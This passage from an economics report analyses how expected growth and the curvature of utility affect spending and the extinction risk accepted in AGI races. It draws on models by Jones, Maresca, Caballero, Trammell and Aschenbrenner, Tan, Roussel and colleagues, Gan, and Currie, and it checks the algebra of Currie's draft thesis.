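| 0.5 | 7.8% | 23% | 88% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

These figures give the years after AGI the same total weight as the years before it. If the benefits of winning lasted much longer than the race, every figure would be higher, but growth would still change spending in the same direction along each row.

Wealth that arrives before AGI has a very different effect from wealth that arrives only afterwards. If present budgets and consumption after AGI both rise tenfold, each side spends the same share of its budget as before, whatever the value of γ. This is because the pain of giving up any given share and the benefit of spending it change by the same factor, G^(1−γ). With γ at 2, a competitor that expects tenfold growth only after AGI reduces its spending from 0.089 units to 0.010. If its present budget also grows tenfold, it spends 0.89. This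 matters because AI could make its developers much richer some years before any of them builds AGI.

### Borrowing against the future

A competitor can sometimes spend its future wealth early, by raising money from lenders or shareholders who believe in its future. Expected wealth then makes spending less painful, much as cash in the bank does.

People who expect to be rich want to borrow more or save less, but it is harder for everyone to do this at once because somebody has to lend what others borrow. Interest rates therefore rise until enough people are willing to lend. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) make this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries, they found that expectations of faster growth raise long-term interest rates after inflation.

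Higher interest rates make a future prize less valuable today, which matters most for companies. Although a company that maximises profit values its tenth billion as much as its first, its investors are people, and they will want a high return for giving up consumption now if they expect to be rich later. With logarithmic utility and tenfold growth, they want at least ten units back for every unit they lend. A prize of 3 units after AGI is then worth only 0.3 today, the same as a prize of 0.3 in a world without growth. If γ is 2, they want 100 units back, and the prize of 3 is worth 0.03. The G^(1−γ) rule can therefore apply even to a company that cares only about money, because its investors value extra consumption less as they get richer.

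That depends on interest rates rising with expectations of AGI, and the evidence is mixed. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, discuss a study by Andrews and Farboodi, who found that yields on US government bonds fell around 17 releases of leading AI models. Falling yields would usually suggest that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, but Kung and Paron doubt that this fully explains the fall. The economist Caleb Maresca offers another possibility in a theoretical paper described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero, but the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Racing would then become cheaper for a government that can borrow at the safe rate, but might become more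 expensive for an AI company that raises money by selling shares.

### Saving for a share of AI labour

People may also spend more today because they expect their present wealth to determine their place in the economy after AGI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) studies this possibility in a model of household saving. In that model, AI takes over all human work when it arrives, and growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30%. The wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI workers, and households that are richer when AI arrives get control of more AI workers.

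A parameter called λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. When λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. When λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more, and at very high values the richest get nearly everything. Saving therefore brings the usual return plus a larger share of AI labour, though that larger share comes at other households' expense. Maresca took the probable arrival dates from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and from the forecasting site Metaculus, which put more weight on the next few years.

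| Forecasts used | One-year interest rate, equal shares (λ = 0) | Shares in proportion to wealth (λ = 1) | Shares tilted strongly to the rich (λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 10.87% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 18.51% |

With λ at 0, households save less because they will soon be rich, as Chow and colleagues would expect, and for the first five to twelve years they run down their capital. With λ at 1, they initially save about 80% of output. They all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so nobody's share of AI labour changes. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone would be better off if they agreed to save less. Most of the effect appears as soon as shares begin to depend on wealth, and a much stronger dependence adds little.

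In the model, the ordinary return on capital falls as households accumulate more capital, but interest rates rise well above that return. A household that lends money gives the borrower a better claim on AI labour and loses that claim itself, so it charges higher interest to compensate.

Maresca's households save heavily in spite of the growth they expect, since growth on its own makes them save less. The G^(1−γ) rule explains why it doesn't also weaken the competition. In Maresca's equations, the strategic benefit of saving one more unit is

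p × (λ / k) × the sum over later years of β^i × w × u′(c)

p is the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, k is the household's capital, w is the wage that AI labour earns, and β^i discounts benefits i years away. Growth multiplies wages by roughly G and the utility of an extra dollar by roughly G^(−γ), so their product changes by a factor of about G^(1−γ). Maresca sets γ at 1, so growth mostly cancels out. With γ at 2, a unit of AI labour would matter less and less to households growing 30% richer every year, so they would have much less reason to save for it.

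The model holds the total amount of labour constant, so saving can move AI workers from one household to another but never create more of them. In reality, savings can pay for data centres, which would increase the supply of AI labour and make saving less self-defeating than the model implies. Maresca acknowledges this alternative but leaves it out to isolate the competition for shares of that labour. The model also assumes that households' choices don't affect when AGI arrives. If their savings brought AGI forward, some of the sacrifice would bring earlier growth for everyone, although it might also leave less time for safety work.

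Real households would not save 80% of their income either. Many need most of what they earn for food and rent, and few have beliefs about AI like those of Cotra or the users of Metaculus. Maresca calls the saving rates "admittedly extreme" and suggests that borrowing limits, differing beliefs or a more gradual arrival of AI would make them more realistic. The model also leaves out the risk of extinction. Chow and colleagues argue that people who fear they may not live to enjoy their savings will save less, which would work against the scramble for wealth.

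These objections cast doubt on the size of the effect more than its direction. As long as present wealth buys a larger share of a valuable future, some people will give up consumption to get it. The same logic could apply to companies that buy up chips and power contracts now because they think latecomers won't be able to get them.

### Wealth that pays for more AI

In Maresca's model, households save because they are competing with one another. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes how growing wealth could pay for more AI even without any rivalry. Workers in this model spend all their wages, and capitalists own the machines. As AI takes over more tasks, a larger share of income goes to the capitalists, who enjoy being wealthy as well as what they buy. Their utility at each moment is

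log c + θW

where W is their wealth and θ is how much they value it for its own sake. Once the economy has settled down, they accept a return of

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

with ρ measuring their impatience. If ρ is 5%, for example, and θ is 1, capitalists with 1 unit of wealth require a return of 2.5%, and they consume 0.025 units a year. If their wealth rises to 4 units, they accept a return of 1% and consume 0.04. Their wealth has quadrupled, but their consumption has risen by only 60%. Cheap capital of this kind can sustain a large stock of data centres that a poorer economy would find too expensive to keep up.

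The result depends on the term θW, which has no diminishing returns. Extra consumption soon adds little to the capitalists' satisfaction, but they value the thousandth unit of wealth as much as the first. In that respect they resemble competitors with γ = 0, for whom growth always makes winning more attractive. However, Caballero's model has no race, and all its capitalists have the same beliefs and interests. The model is evidence about how much money might be available for AI, but not about whether a richer company would use that money to beat a rival.

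A rise in share prices makes capitalists richer on paper, but it produces no chips or power stations. In Caballero's accounts, the capital gain cancels out, and capitalists can consume only what their capital earns minus what they invest. They therefore have to consume less to finance an investment boom, just when they look richest. One AI company can sell shares at a high price and spend the proceeds on computers, but the buyers have to consume less or invest less elsewhere to pay for those shares.

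Some signs of this appeared in the United States in 2026. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) reports that data-centre investment was pushing interest rates up, but that lower housing investment was offsetting the pressure for the time being. Horwich also reports that people were consuming more because they felt wealthier, which is the opposite of what Caballero's capitalists do during a boom. This extra consumption leaves fewer resources for AI.

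A boom can increase investment even if the expected wealth never arrives. In Caballero's model, the economy starts with little AI capital, and investors with accurate beliefs would keep it that way. It reaches the state with abundant AI capital only if investors overestimate the returns for a while, which raises share prices and speeds up construction. Their optimism fades as disappointing results come in. If they have built enough by then, the economy continues towards the high-capital state without that optimism. If they haven't, share prices crash and the capital stock slowly shrinks back to its starting level. In both cases, investors consume less to fund the data centres and don't get the extra returns they hoped for.

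## Why people who expect to be rich accept less risk of extinction

When competitors race by giving up safety instead of money, growth increases both the prize and what they risk losing. Which increases faster depends partly on how much people value being alive relative to consumption. Jones quantified that comparison in a model with a single decision-maker and no rival, first in the 2023 working paper and then in the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

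### How far to push AI

Jones's decision-maker acts on behalf of everyone and chooses the level of AI use, a. Consumption starts at 1. After a units of AI use, consumption and the chance of survival are

c = e^(ga) and S = e^(−δa)

Here g is the growth from each unit of AI use, and δ is the extinction risk it adds. In the main example g is 10% and δ is 1%, a figure Jones admits is made up. Ten units would make people 2.7 times as rich and leave a 90% chance of survival. In the model, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and any survivors consume c forever.

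The decision-maker wants S × u(c) to be as large as possible. One more unit of AI use raises consumption by g × c, which is worth g × c × u′(c) in utility. It also brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). AI use should go on until the two are equal, and rearranging that condition gives

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

v(c) is the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. The numerator is the utility that a person loses by not living the year. Dividing by u′(c) converts it into goods, and dividing by c turns the goods into a multiple of what the person consumes in a year.

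Economists estimate this value from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average. Jones uses $10 million for a typical 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which comes to $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v(c), the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, is about 6. For small risks, this implies that people would give up about 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year.

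When v(c) is 6, people would give up 6% of their consumption to avoid a 1% risk of extinction. The first unit of AI use carries that risk but raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth taking. As people get richer, v(c) rises, and they would give up a larger share of their consumption to avoid the same risk. They should stop when v(c) reaches 10, because the risk then cancels out the 10% gain.

How soon that happens depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold before v(c) reaches 10. That takes 40 units of AI use, and the decision-maker accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. That takes 4.5 units of AI use and carries a 4% risk of extinction. With γ at 3, the risk is 2%. If each unit of AI use carries a 2% risk instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting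 v(c) of 6, and the decision-maker should not use the AI at all.

By the same rule, poorer countries accept more risk. With γ at 2, a country with half of US consumption has a v(c) of 2.5. Acting alone, it would accept an 11% risk of extinction to reach the same consumption level, 1.57 times that of the US today. A country with twice US consumption has a v(c) of 13 and would accept no risk. The gap is much smaller with logarithmic utility, under which the poorer country would accept a 37% risk and the richer one 28%.

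Wealth does not make everyone more careful, though. When γ is 0.5, v(c) falls from 6 towards 2 as people get richer, and the decision-maker never has a reason to stop.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a second version of the model, the only choice is whether to adopt AI, which carries a one-off risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. In the longer-lives columns, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy.

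| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Some economists use "singularity" to mean growth that keeps speeding up until consumption becomes infinite. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk of extinction, because utility has a ceiling. Utility is 6 today and the ceiling is 7, so jumping straight to the ceiling would justify a risk of one in seven, about 14%. But ordinary growth would take people part of the way there anyway, which halves the figure. When γ is 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

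Longer lives greatly raise the risk of extinction people would accept, because extra years, unlike extra goods, don't lose their value as people get more of them. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, on top of the 1% chance of dying. Halving the death rate cuts the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, so the same yearly utility adds up to a third more over the future. That gain alone would justify a 25% risk, and faster growth raises the figure to 29%. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the jump in acceptable risk was the surprise in the results.

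Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument further by considering only the interests of people alive now. All of them will die without a medical breakthrough, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving more weight to later generations doesn't necessarily reverse this conclusion. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, but if people live longer, it rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would benefit from longer lives too.

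All these figures compare a world with AI to a world without it. In a race, however, somebody builds AGI whichever side wins. If the cures reach both sides, they raise the value of winning and losing in the same proportion, so neither side has a new reason to take risks to win.

Both have a reason to hurry. If AGI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, about one more person in 200 would die for each year it is delayed. For people alive now, avoiding these deaths by getting AGI a year sooner would be worth roughly half a percentage point of extra extinction risk.

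### The extra risk worth taking to win

Suppose a competitor will certainly lose if it is careful, but can make certain of winning by adding a probability p of killing everyone. The gamble is worth taking as long as (1 − p) × u(winner) is larger than u(loser). The largest acceptable extra risk is therefore

p = 1 − u(loser) / u(winner)

The figures in the next table are original calculations using Jones's utility function, not published results. They assume that the loser consumes 70% as much as the winner (b = 0.3). In the first row, utility equals consumption, so zero consumption has zero utility. In the other rows, life at the starting level of consumption has a utility of 6.

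| Preferences | No growth (G = 1) | Tenfold growth (G = 10) | Thousandfold growth (G = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility equals consumption | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| γ = 0 | 5.0% | 20% | 30% |
| γ = 0.5 | 5.4% | 10% | 15% |
| γ = 1 | 5.9% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| γ = 2 | 7.1% | 0.6% | 0.006% |

With linear utility, as in the earlier examples, growth leaves the acceptable risk at b if utility equals consumption, and raises it towards b if being alive also has value of its own. With logarithmic utility, growth makes the competitor more careful, and with γ at 2, it makes the competitor willing to take almost no risk.

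The last two rows fall for different reasons, which show up if the formula is rewritten as the gain from winning divided by what the winner stands to lose:

p = [u(winner) − u(loser)] / u(winner)

With logarithmic utility, the gain is 0.36 for any G. Tenfold growth raises the denominator from 6 to 8.30, so the acceptable risk falls from 5.9% to 4.3% entirely because people have more to lose. With γ at 2, tenfold growth cuts the gain from 0.43 to 0.043 and raises the denominator only from 6 to 6.9. Most of the fall in acceptable risk then comes from the smaller gain, which alone would lower it from 7.1% to 0.7%. The larger loss alone would lower it only to 6.2%.

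Growth can make a competitor more careful even while it makes winning more attractive, because it gives people more to lose. Growth shrinks the gain from winning only when γ is above 1, but it lowers the acceptable risk whenever γ is above 1 − 1/v, where v is the value of a year of life at the starting level. If v is 6, the threshold is about 0.83. A competitor with a γ of 0.9 that expects tenfold growth would therefore spend more money to win than it would without growth, but its largest acceptable risk would fall from 5.8% to 5.1%.

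Real competitors can usually only improve their odds of winning, not turn certain defeat into certain victory. With logarithmic utility and tenfold growth, a competitor would accept at most a 0.44% extra risk of extinction to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, compared with 0.61% without growth. Both risks are small, but a decision-maker who cared equally about both sides would accept no extra risk just to change which one won, because one side's gain is the other's loss and the danger falls on both.

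### Safety as a luxury

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same preferences to ask how danger changes over time as a society gets richer. In a 2024 draft of their paper, technology A improves steadily and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that they actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, whether by banning dangerous methods or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

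δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, and β is larger than both α and 1. Take α as 1 and β as 2. If people consume all they can, doubling the technology doubles the risk. But halving the fraction they consume cuts the risk to a quarter, so a society whose technology has doubled can keep its old standard of living and face half the old risk.

While people are poor, they badly need more consumption and the future is worth less to them, so the planner may give up no consumption for safety and let the risk rise. Once they are rich, they can easily spare a little consumption and life is worth more to them. With γ at 2, and once the value of the future has levelled off, an eightfold improvement in technology leads the planner to double consumption and halve the yearly risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon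 Kuznets's suggestion that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop. If utility is curved enough, the risk falls so fast that civilisation has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe, even though new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless policy responds.

In the model, people don't have to be rich already to accept less risk of extinction. A planner who expects faster growth tightens safety today because there is a better future to protect. The effect comes only from the larger loss that extinction would cause, since goods are as scarce as before. When γ is 2, the effect is modest because utility has a ceiling. Expected growth can then make survival at most a sixth more valuable than it would be if consumption stayed at today's level. With logarithmic utility, a permanent tenfold rise in consumption makes survival 38% more valuable.

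In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. One reason is the planner's greater willingness to pay. The others are that faster progress brings technical solutions sooner and shortens the time the world spends in a dangerous condition. A world that stops advancing while it still has nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens faces the same danger every year until one of them causes a catastrophe.

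The danger of building AGI may be different, because much of it could come from the act of building it. The 2024 draft treats such dangers separately and finds that speeding up has an ambiguous effect on them. If an experiment is equally risky whenever people do it, doing it sooner doesn't change the chance of surviving it.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised another objection to an earlier form of the model. According to a *Summary* of his argument, the model treated consumption as the source of the risk, but the most worrying risks probably come from technology, so getting richer would not necessarily make people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model does not have this weakness, and risk does rise with technology in that model. Their conclusion still depends on policy that can reduce the risk at an affordable price, and they acknowledge that sufficiently bad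 policy would reverse it.

Their planner, like Jones's, has no rivals, so it gets the safety it gives up consumption for. A country that makes the same trade may just hand the lead to one that doesn't. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued in a 2019 forum discussion that fear of being conquered can lead states to develop dangerous technology however much their people consume. Currie addresses this by adding a rival to Jones's model. The trailing side then weighs the gain from winning against the risk that racing adds.

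### When extinction drops out of the decision

Being richer deters a competitor only from risks that it can avoid by holding back. If the rival will build equally dangerous AGI at the same moment anyway, holding back protects nobody. David Tan turns this into a formal result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The first side to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are

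leader: (1 − s) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: s × π × V − (1 − π) × D

V is the value of AGI, s the follower's share of it, π the chance that AGI turns out safe, D the cost of ruin to each side and I the cost of investing. Each side deploys as soon as leading is better than following. Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves

(1 − 2s) × π × V − I

The ruin term is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels when their payoffs are compared. Suppose V is 100, s is 0.3, π is 0.9, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The leader expects −47 and the follower −73, so each would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If D is 10,000, they expect −947 and −973, and leading is still better by 26.

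Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect the peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant it is to strike. In Tan's AGI race, not deploying means letting the rival deploy.

Tan's players value every unit equally, but the same subtraction also works with curved utility. The result is the chance of safety times the utility gain from winning, minus the cost of investing. This doesn't depend on what people have to lose, so growth discourages racing only if γ is above 1 and the utility gain from winning shrinks.

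The result holds only if the follower faces exactly the same danger as the leader. In Tan's equation for π, AGI becomes safer the longer developers work on safety, but the comparison between leading and following assumes that the rival deploys at once. If the rival would instead deploy a year later, when π would be 0.92, the follower would face an 8% risk instead of 10%. Ignoring any losses from the delay, waiting then becomes the better choice once D exceeds 1,270, so D affects the decision again, as does anything that gives people more to lose.

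D also affects the payoff from leading when one side is more careful than the other, because the payoff then includes an extra D × (π of one's own AGI − π of the rival's). A side that knows it is more reckless has a reason to let the other go first, which gets stronger as D rises. Tan considers the opposite case, in which each side believes that its own AGI would be safer, and calls the extra term the "saviour premium". In that case, the worse a catastrophe would be, the harder both sides race. A richer future that gave them more to lose would have the same effect, so long as each distrusted the other's safety work.

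One of Tan's proposed remedies would put some of the cost on the leader alone. A developer would have to post a deposit before deploying AGI and would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The follower doesn't pay, so the penalty doesn't cancel out. Fully correcting the incentive would take a deposit of twice the cost of ruin, which Tan acknowledges nobody could afford, but a smaller one would still deter to some extent.

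### How much danger racing adds

Racing itself probably adds risk. Rendall and colleagues expect it to discourage the United States and China from cooperating on safety research and to tempt programmers to loosen the restraints on their systems. *Against racing to AGI* adds the risk of nuclear instability. But a side that sees these dangers may still blame most of them on its rival. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

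Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries whose choices do change the danger. Each can race towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe, which removes the danger from its own side but makes it slower. The 15% is their estimate from surveys of AI researchers. When the countries start level and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the formulas give these chances:

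| | Country's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| It races alone | 82% | 12.3% |
| Only the rival races | 18% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 50% | 15% |

Racing raises a country's chance of winning by 32 percentage points whatever the rival does. It brings a 12.3% risk of catastrophe if the rival has paused, but adds only 2.7 points to the risk if the rival is already racing. Tan's race is the extreme case, in which joining in adds no risk.

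Roussel and colleagues compare the harm from a catastrophe with the value of a safe win. If the winner takes everything, a country should pause alongside a paused rival once the harm is 1.6 times the value of a safe win. It should pause while its rival races only once the harm is 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, the two countries can settle into either pausing or racing together, depending on trust. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds.

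Their thresholds can be restated in terms of p, the largest acceptable extra risk from the earlier table. A country does better by racing only if p is above 39% when its rival pauses, or above 10% when its rival races. With b at 0.3 and logarithmic utility, p is 5.9% without growth and 4.3% with tenfold growth, so both countries pause either way. With γ at 0, tenfold growth raises p from 5% to 20%, so each country goes from pausing whatever the other does to pausing only if it trusts the other to pause too.

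## A race model in which faster growth reduces racing

In Currie's *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, competitors choose how far to push AI, and the further they push it, the richer any survivors become. Roussel and colleagues instead fix the payoffs of their race in advance. In Currie's model, faster growth reduces racing, measured as the extra extinction risk that competitors accept.

This bachelor's thesis is still a draft. Two explanations have "TODO" in place of a phrase, and a few printed figures and formulas are wrong. The result is therefore only as credible as its algebra, which is short enough to check.

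### The race without growth

The rules of the race come from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 in a disaster. The parameter e, called "enmity" in the paper, plays the same role as b.

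Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. To draw level, the follower has to make its safety Δ lower than the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the follower expects s − Δ from winning and s × (1 − e) from losing. These are equal when

s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.3, the leader's safety is one third, so the chance of disaster is two in three. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would overtake it.

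Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its own capability has less reason to take risks. Take two teams with enmity of 0.3 whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.3. By their formulas, the chance of disaster is 50% if the teams know neither capability, 85% if each knows only its own, and 67% if each knows both.

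The model does not include growth. If growth multiplies every payoff by ten, the payoffs become 10, 7 and 0 instead of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the leader's safety is still Δ/e. If only the winner gets the growth, the loser's 0.7 is 7% of the winner's 10, so enmity is effectively 0.93 and the leader's safety falls from 33% to 11%.

More recent models have the same property. Roussel and colleagues set a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 1 minus the winner's advantage. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe leaves them all with nothing. If they avoid one, each keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π, with better odds for companies that finish sooner. With N companies, their speed depends on the prize only through its share of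 the total,

Π / (Π + N × B)

If growth makes both Π and B ten times larger, this share doesn't change and neither does the race. But the race intensifies if only the prize grows. In Gan's example with three companies, a prize equal to B leads each company to put 8% of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. With a prize of 3B, each puts in 50% and the chance is 75%. With a prize of 9B, each puts in 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%. The risk levels are illustrative, since Gan chose the settings so that putting in 50% would carry a 75% risk.

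### Adding growth

Currie puts this race into the setting of Jones's model. After *a* units of AI use, the winner again consumes e^(ga) and everyone survives with probability e^(−σa), where g is the growth and σ the extinction risk from each unit (Jones's δ). The loser gets 1 − b of the winner's consumption. Only the winner builds AGI, so only the winner's AI use affects consumption and survival.

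The leader starts with a lead of Δ, measured in units of AI use, and wins ties. So if the leader uses *a* units, the follower must use more than *a* + Δ to win.

Utility is logarithmic, so the winner's is ū + ga. A planner with no rival would stop at

a* = 1/σ − ū/g

The leader would like to stop there too, but it can do so only if the follower would then rather lose than overtake it. When the two options are equally good for the follower,

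e^(−σΔ) × (ū + ga) = ū + ga + log(1 − b)

The left side is the utility of winning, reduced by the danger of the extra Δ units. The right side is the utility of losing, where log(1 − b) is negative. Both sides should also be multiplied by the chance of surviving the leader's own a units, but that cancels out. Collecting the terms in ū + ga gives

ū + ga = −log(1 − b) / (1 − e^(−σΔ))

and solving for a gives the level of AI use at which the follower gives up:

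a_NE = [−log(1 − b) / (1 − e^(−σΔ)) − ū] / g

NE stands for Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The leader uses the larger of a_NE and a*. Going below a_NE would make it lose the race, and going above both would add needless risk.

Currie's main example sets b at 0.3, the lead at 1.8, g at 10%, σ at 1% and ū at 6. The figure for b is a guess based on Japan, whose GDP per person had reached about 77% of the American level by 1980, 35 years after it lost a war to the United States. With these numbers, −log(1 − b) is 0.357 and 1 − e^(−σΔ) is 0.0178, so the follower gives up when the winner's utility reaches 20. That takes 140 units of AI use, compared with 40 for the planner. The chance of survival is 25% in the race and 67% under the planner. The draft prints these as 0.25% and 0.67%, but they are clearly meant to be fractions.

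Both competitors would be better off without AI. The leader's expected utility is 4.9, compared with 6 if nobody used AI and 6.7 if the leader could stop at 40 units.

As in the previous section, the follower chooses between certain defeat and a victory that adds some risk of killing everyone, here 1.8%. The largest added risk the follower will accept is still 2.8% when consumption grows a thousandfold. It falls to 1.8% when consumption grows about 1.2 million-fold, and at that point the follower gives up.

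### Why faster growth means less racing

The right side of the equation for ū + ga doesn't contain g, so in the example it equals 20 however fast AI makes the economy grow, and g × a_NE is always 14. Consumption is e^(ga), so the follower gives up at the same level of wealth whether growth is fast or slow. If each unit of AI use brings more growth, the leader needs fewer units to reach that wealth, and everyone faces less risk on the way.

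Faster growth therefore doesn't make anyone more careful at a given level of wealth. It makes them rich enough to be careful sooner.

Currie proves that a_NE falls as g rises, and that fast enough growth brings it down to the planner's level. The table applies the two formulas to different growth rates. The figures for growth rates other than 10% are this report's calculations, not the thesis's.

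| Growth per unit of AI use (g) | Follower gives up at (a_NE) | Planner stops at (a*) | Survival in the race | Survival under the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 280 | 0 | 6% | 100% |
| 10% | 140 | 40 | 25% | 67% |
| 15% | 93 | 60 | 39% | 55% |
| 20% | 70 | 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 47 | 80 | 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 28 | 88 | 41% | 41% |

Faster growth makes the race safer until growth reaches 20%. At that point, the level of AI use that deters the follower is also the level the leader would choose with no rival. Above 20%, the follower is no longer a threat, but the leader uses more AI because each unit brings more wealth. The chance of survival falls again, towards 37% for extremely fast growth.

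The last column explains the reversal. A planner always accepts more risk when growth is faster, because the reward is larger. Racing adds further risk, which faster growth reduces and eventually eliminates. Rivalry lowers the chance of survival by 42 percentage points at 10% growth, by 15 or 16 points at 15%, and not at all from 20% upwards. Faster growth therefore reduces racing throughout the table, but it reduces the risk of extinction only in the upper half.

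### How far the lead matters

A larger lead makes overtaking more dangerous, because the follower has to add more AI use to win. At 10% growth, the chance of survival is 5% with a lead of 1, 25% with a lead of 1.8 and 55% with a lead of 3. With a lead of 3.6 or more, the leader can stop at the planner's level.

As the lead shrinks towards zero, so does the risk added by overtaking, so no realistic amount of wealth would deter the follower. This case resembles the race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the severity of ruin does not affect the decision. With a larger lead, the follower in Currie's race can avoid some of the danger by accepting defeat.

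In this model, the follower threatens to overtake the leader but never does, because the leader uses enough AI to make that threat not credible. This works because both sides know exactly who would win. In the race modeled by Roussel and colleagues, winning depends on chance, and they find cases in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races in the hope of catching up.

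In this model, the leader also cannot get the follower to slow down by slowing down first. If the leader slowed below a_NE, the follower would overtake it. UChicago Harris reports the opposite for the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a firm that can credibly commit to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too.

The draft thesis has both sides choose at the same time, which allows more than the one equilibrium it claims. Only the winner's AI use counts, so a follower that is going to lose doesn't care how much it uses. If it chose 201.8 units, for instance, the leader would have to use 200 to stay ahead. Neither side could then do better by changing its own choice, so 200 is also an equilibrium, as is any other level above a_NE. The thesis's equilibrium is unique if the leader chooses first and the follower then responds.

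### The shape of preferences

With logarithmic utility, the wealth effect reduces racing in this model, but very slowly. The follower would keep accepting a 1.8% risk of killing everyone to avoid having 30% less than the winner until consumption had risen 1.2 million-fold. For a typical American, that would mean going from about $40,000 a year to $48 billion.

A footnote in the thesis gives the formula for other values of γ. With γ at 2 and the other numbers unchanged, the follower gives up once consumption has risen 3.6-fold, to about $143,000 a year. At 10% growth, that takes 13 units of AI use instead of 140, and the chance of survival is 88% instead of 25%.

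The reversal also disappears when γ is 2. Survival rises to 94% at 20% growth and 96% at 50%. The follower stops being a threat at about 24% growth, but above that rate the planner's level of AI use also falls as growth gets faster. With fast growth, a few units of AI use bring people close to the ceiling on utility, so there is little reason to risk using more.

Currie correctly states that the results carry over to values of γ above 1, but they fail for values only slightly below 1. When γ is below 1, the follower will always accept some risk to win, even if everyone is infinitely rich. With b at 0.3 and γ at 0.9, it would accept a risk of at least 3.5%, and overtaking requires only 1.8%, so no level of wealth deters it. The model then has no equilibrium, because each side always wants to outdo the other. With these numbers, the follower gives up at some level of wealth only if γ is above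 about 0.95.

So two values of γ that would be hard to tell apart in data, 0.9 and 1, lead to completely different races.

### Growth from the follower's extra AI use

One step in the derivation is questionable. To win, the follower has to use Δ more units of AI than the leader would have used, and these units add risk. But the thesis's equation has the same consumption on both sides, so in the model the extra units bring no growth.

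This makes sense if growth depends on how capable the AI is. The leader starts with more capable AI, and the follower's extra units only bring its own AI up to the same level. But the thesis defines consumption as depending on the winner's AI use, so the extra units should make people richer.

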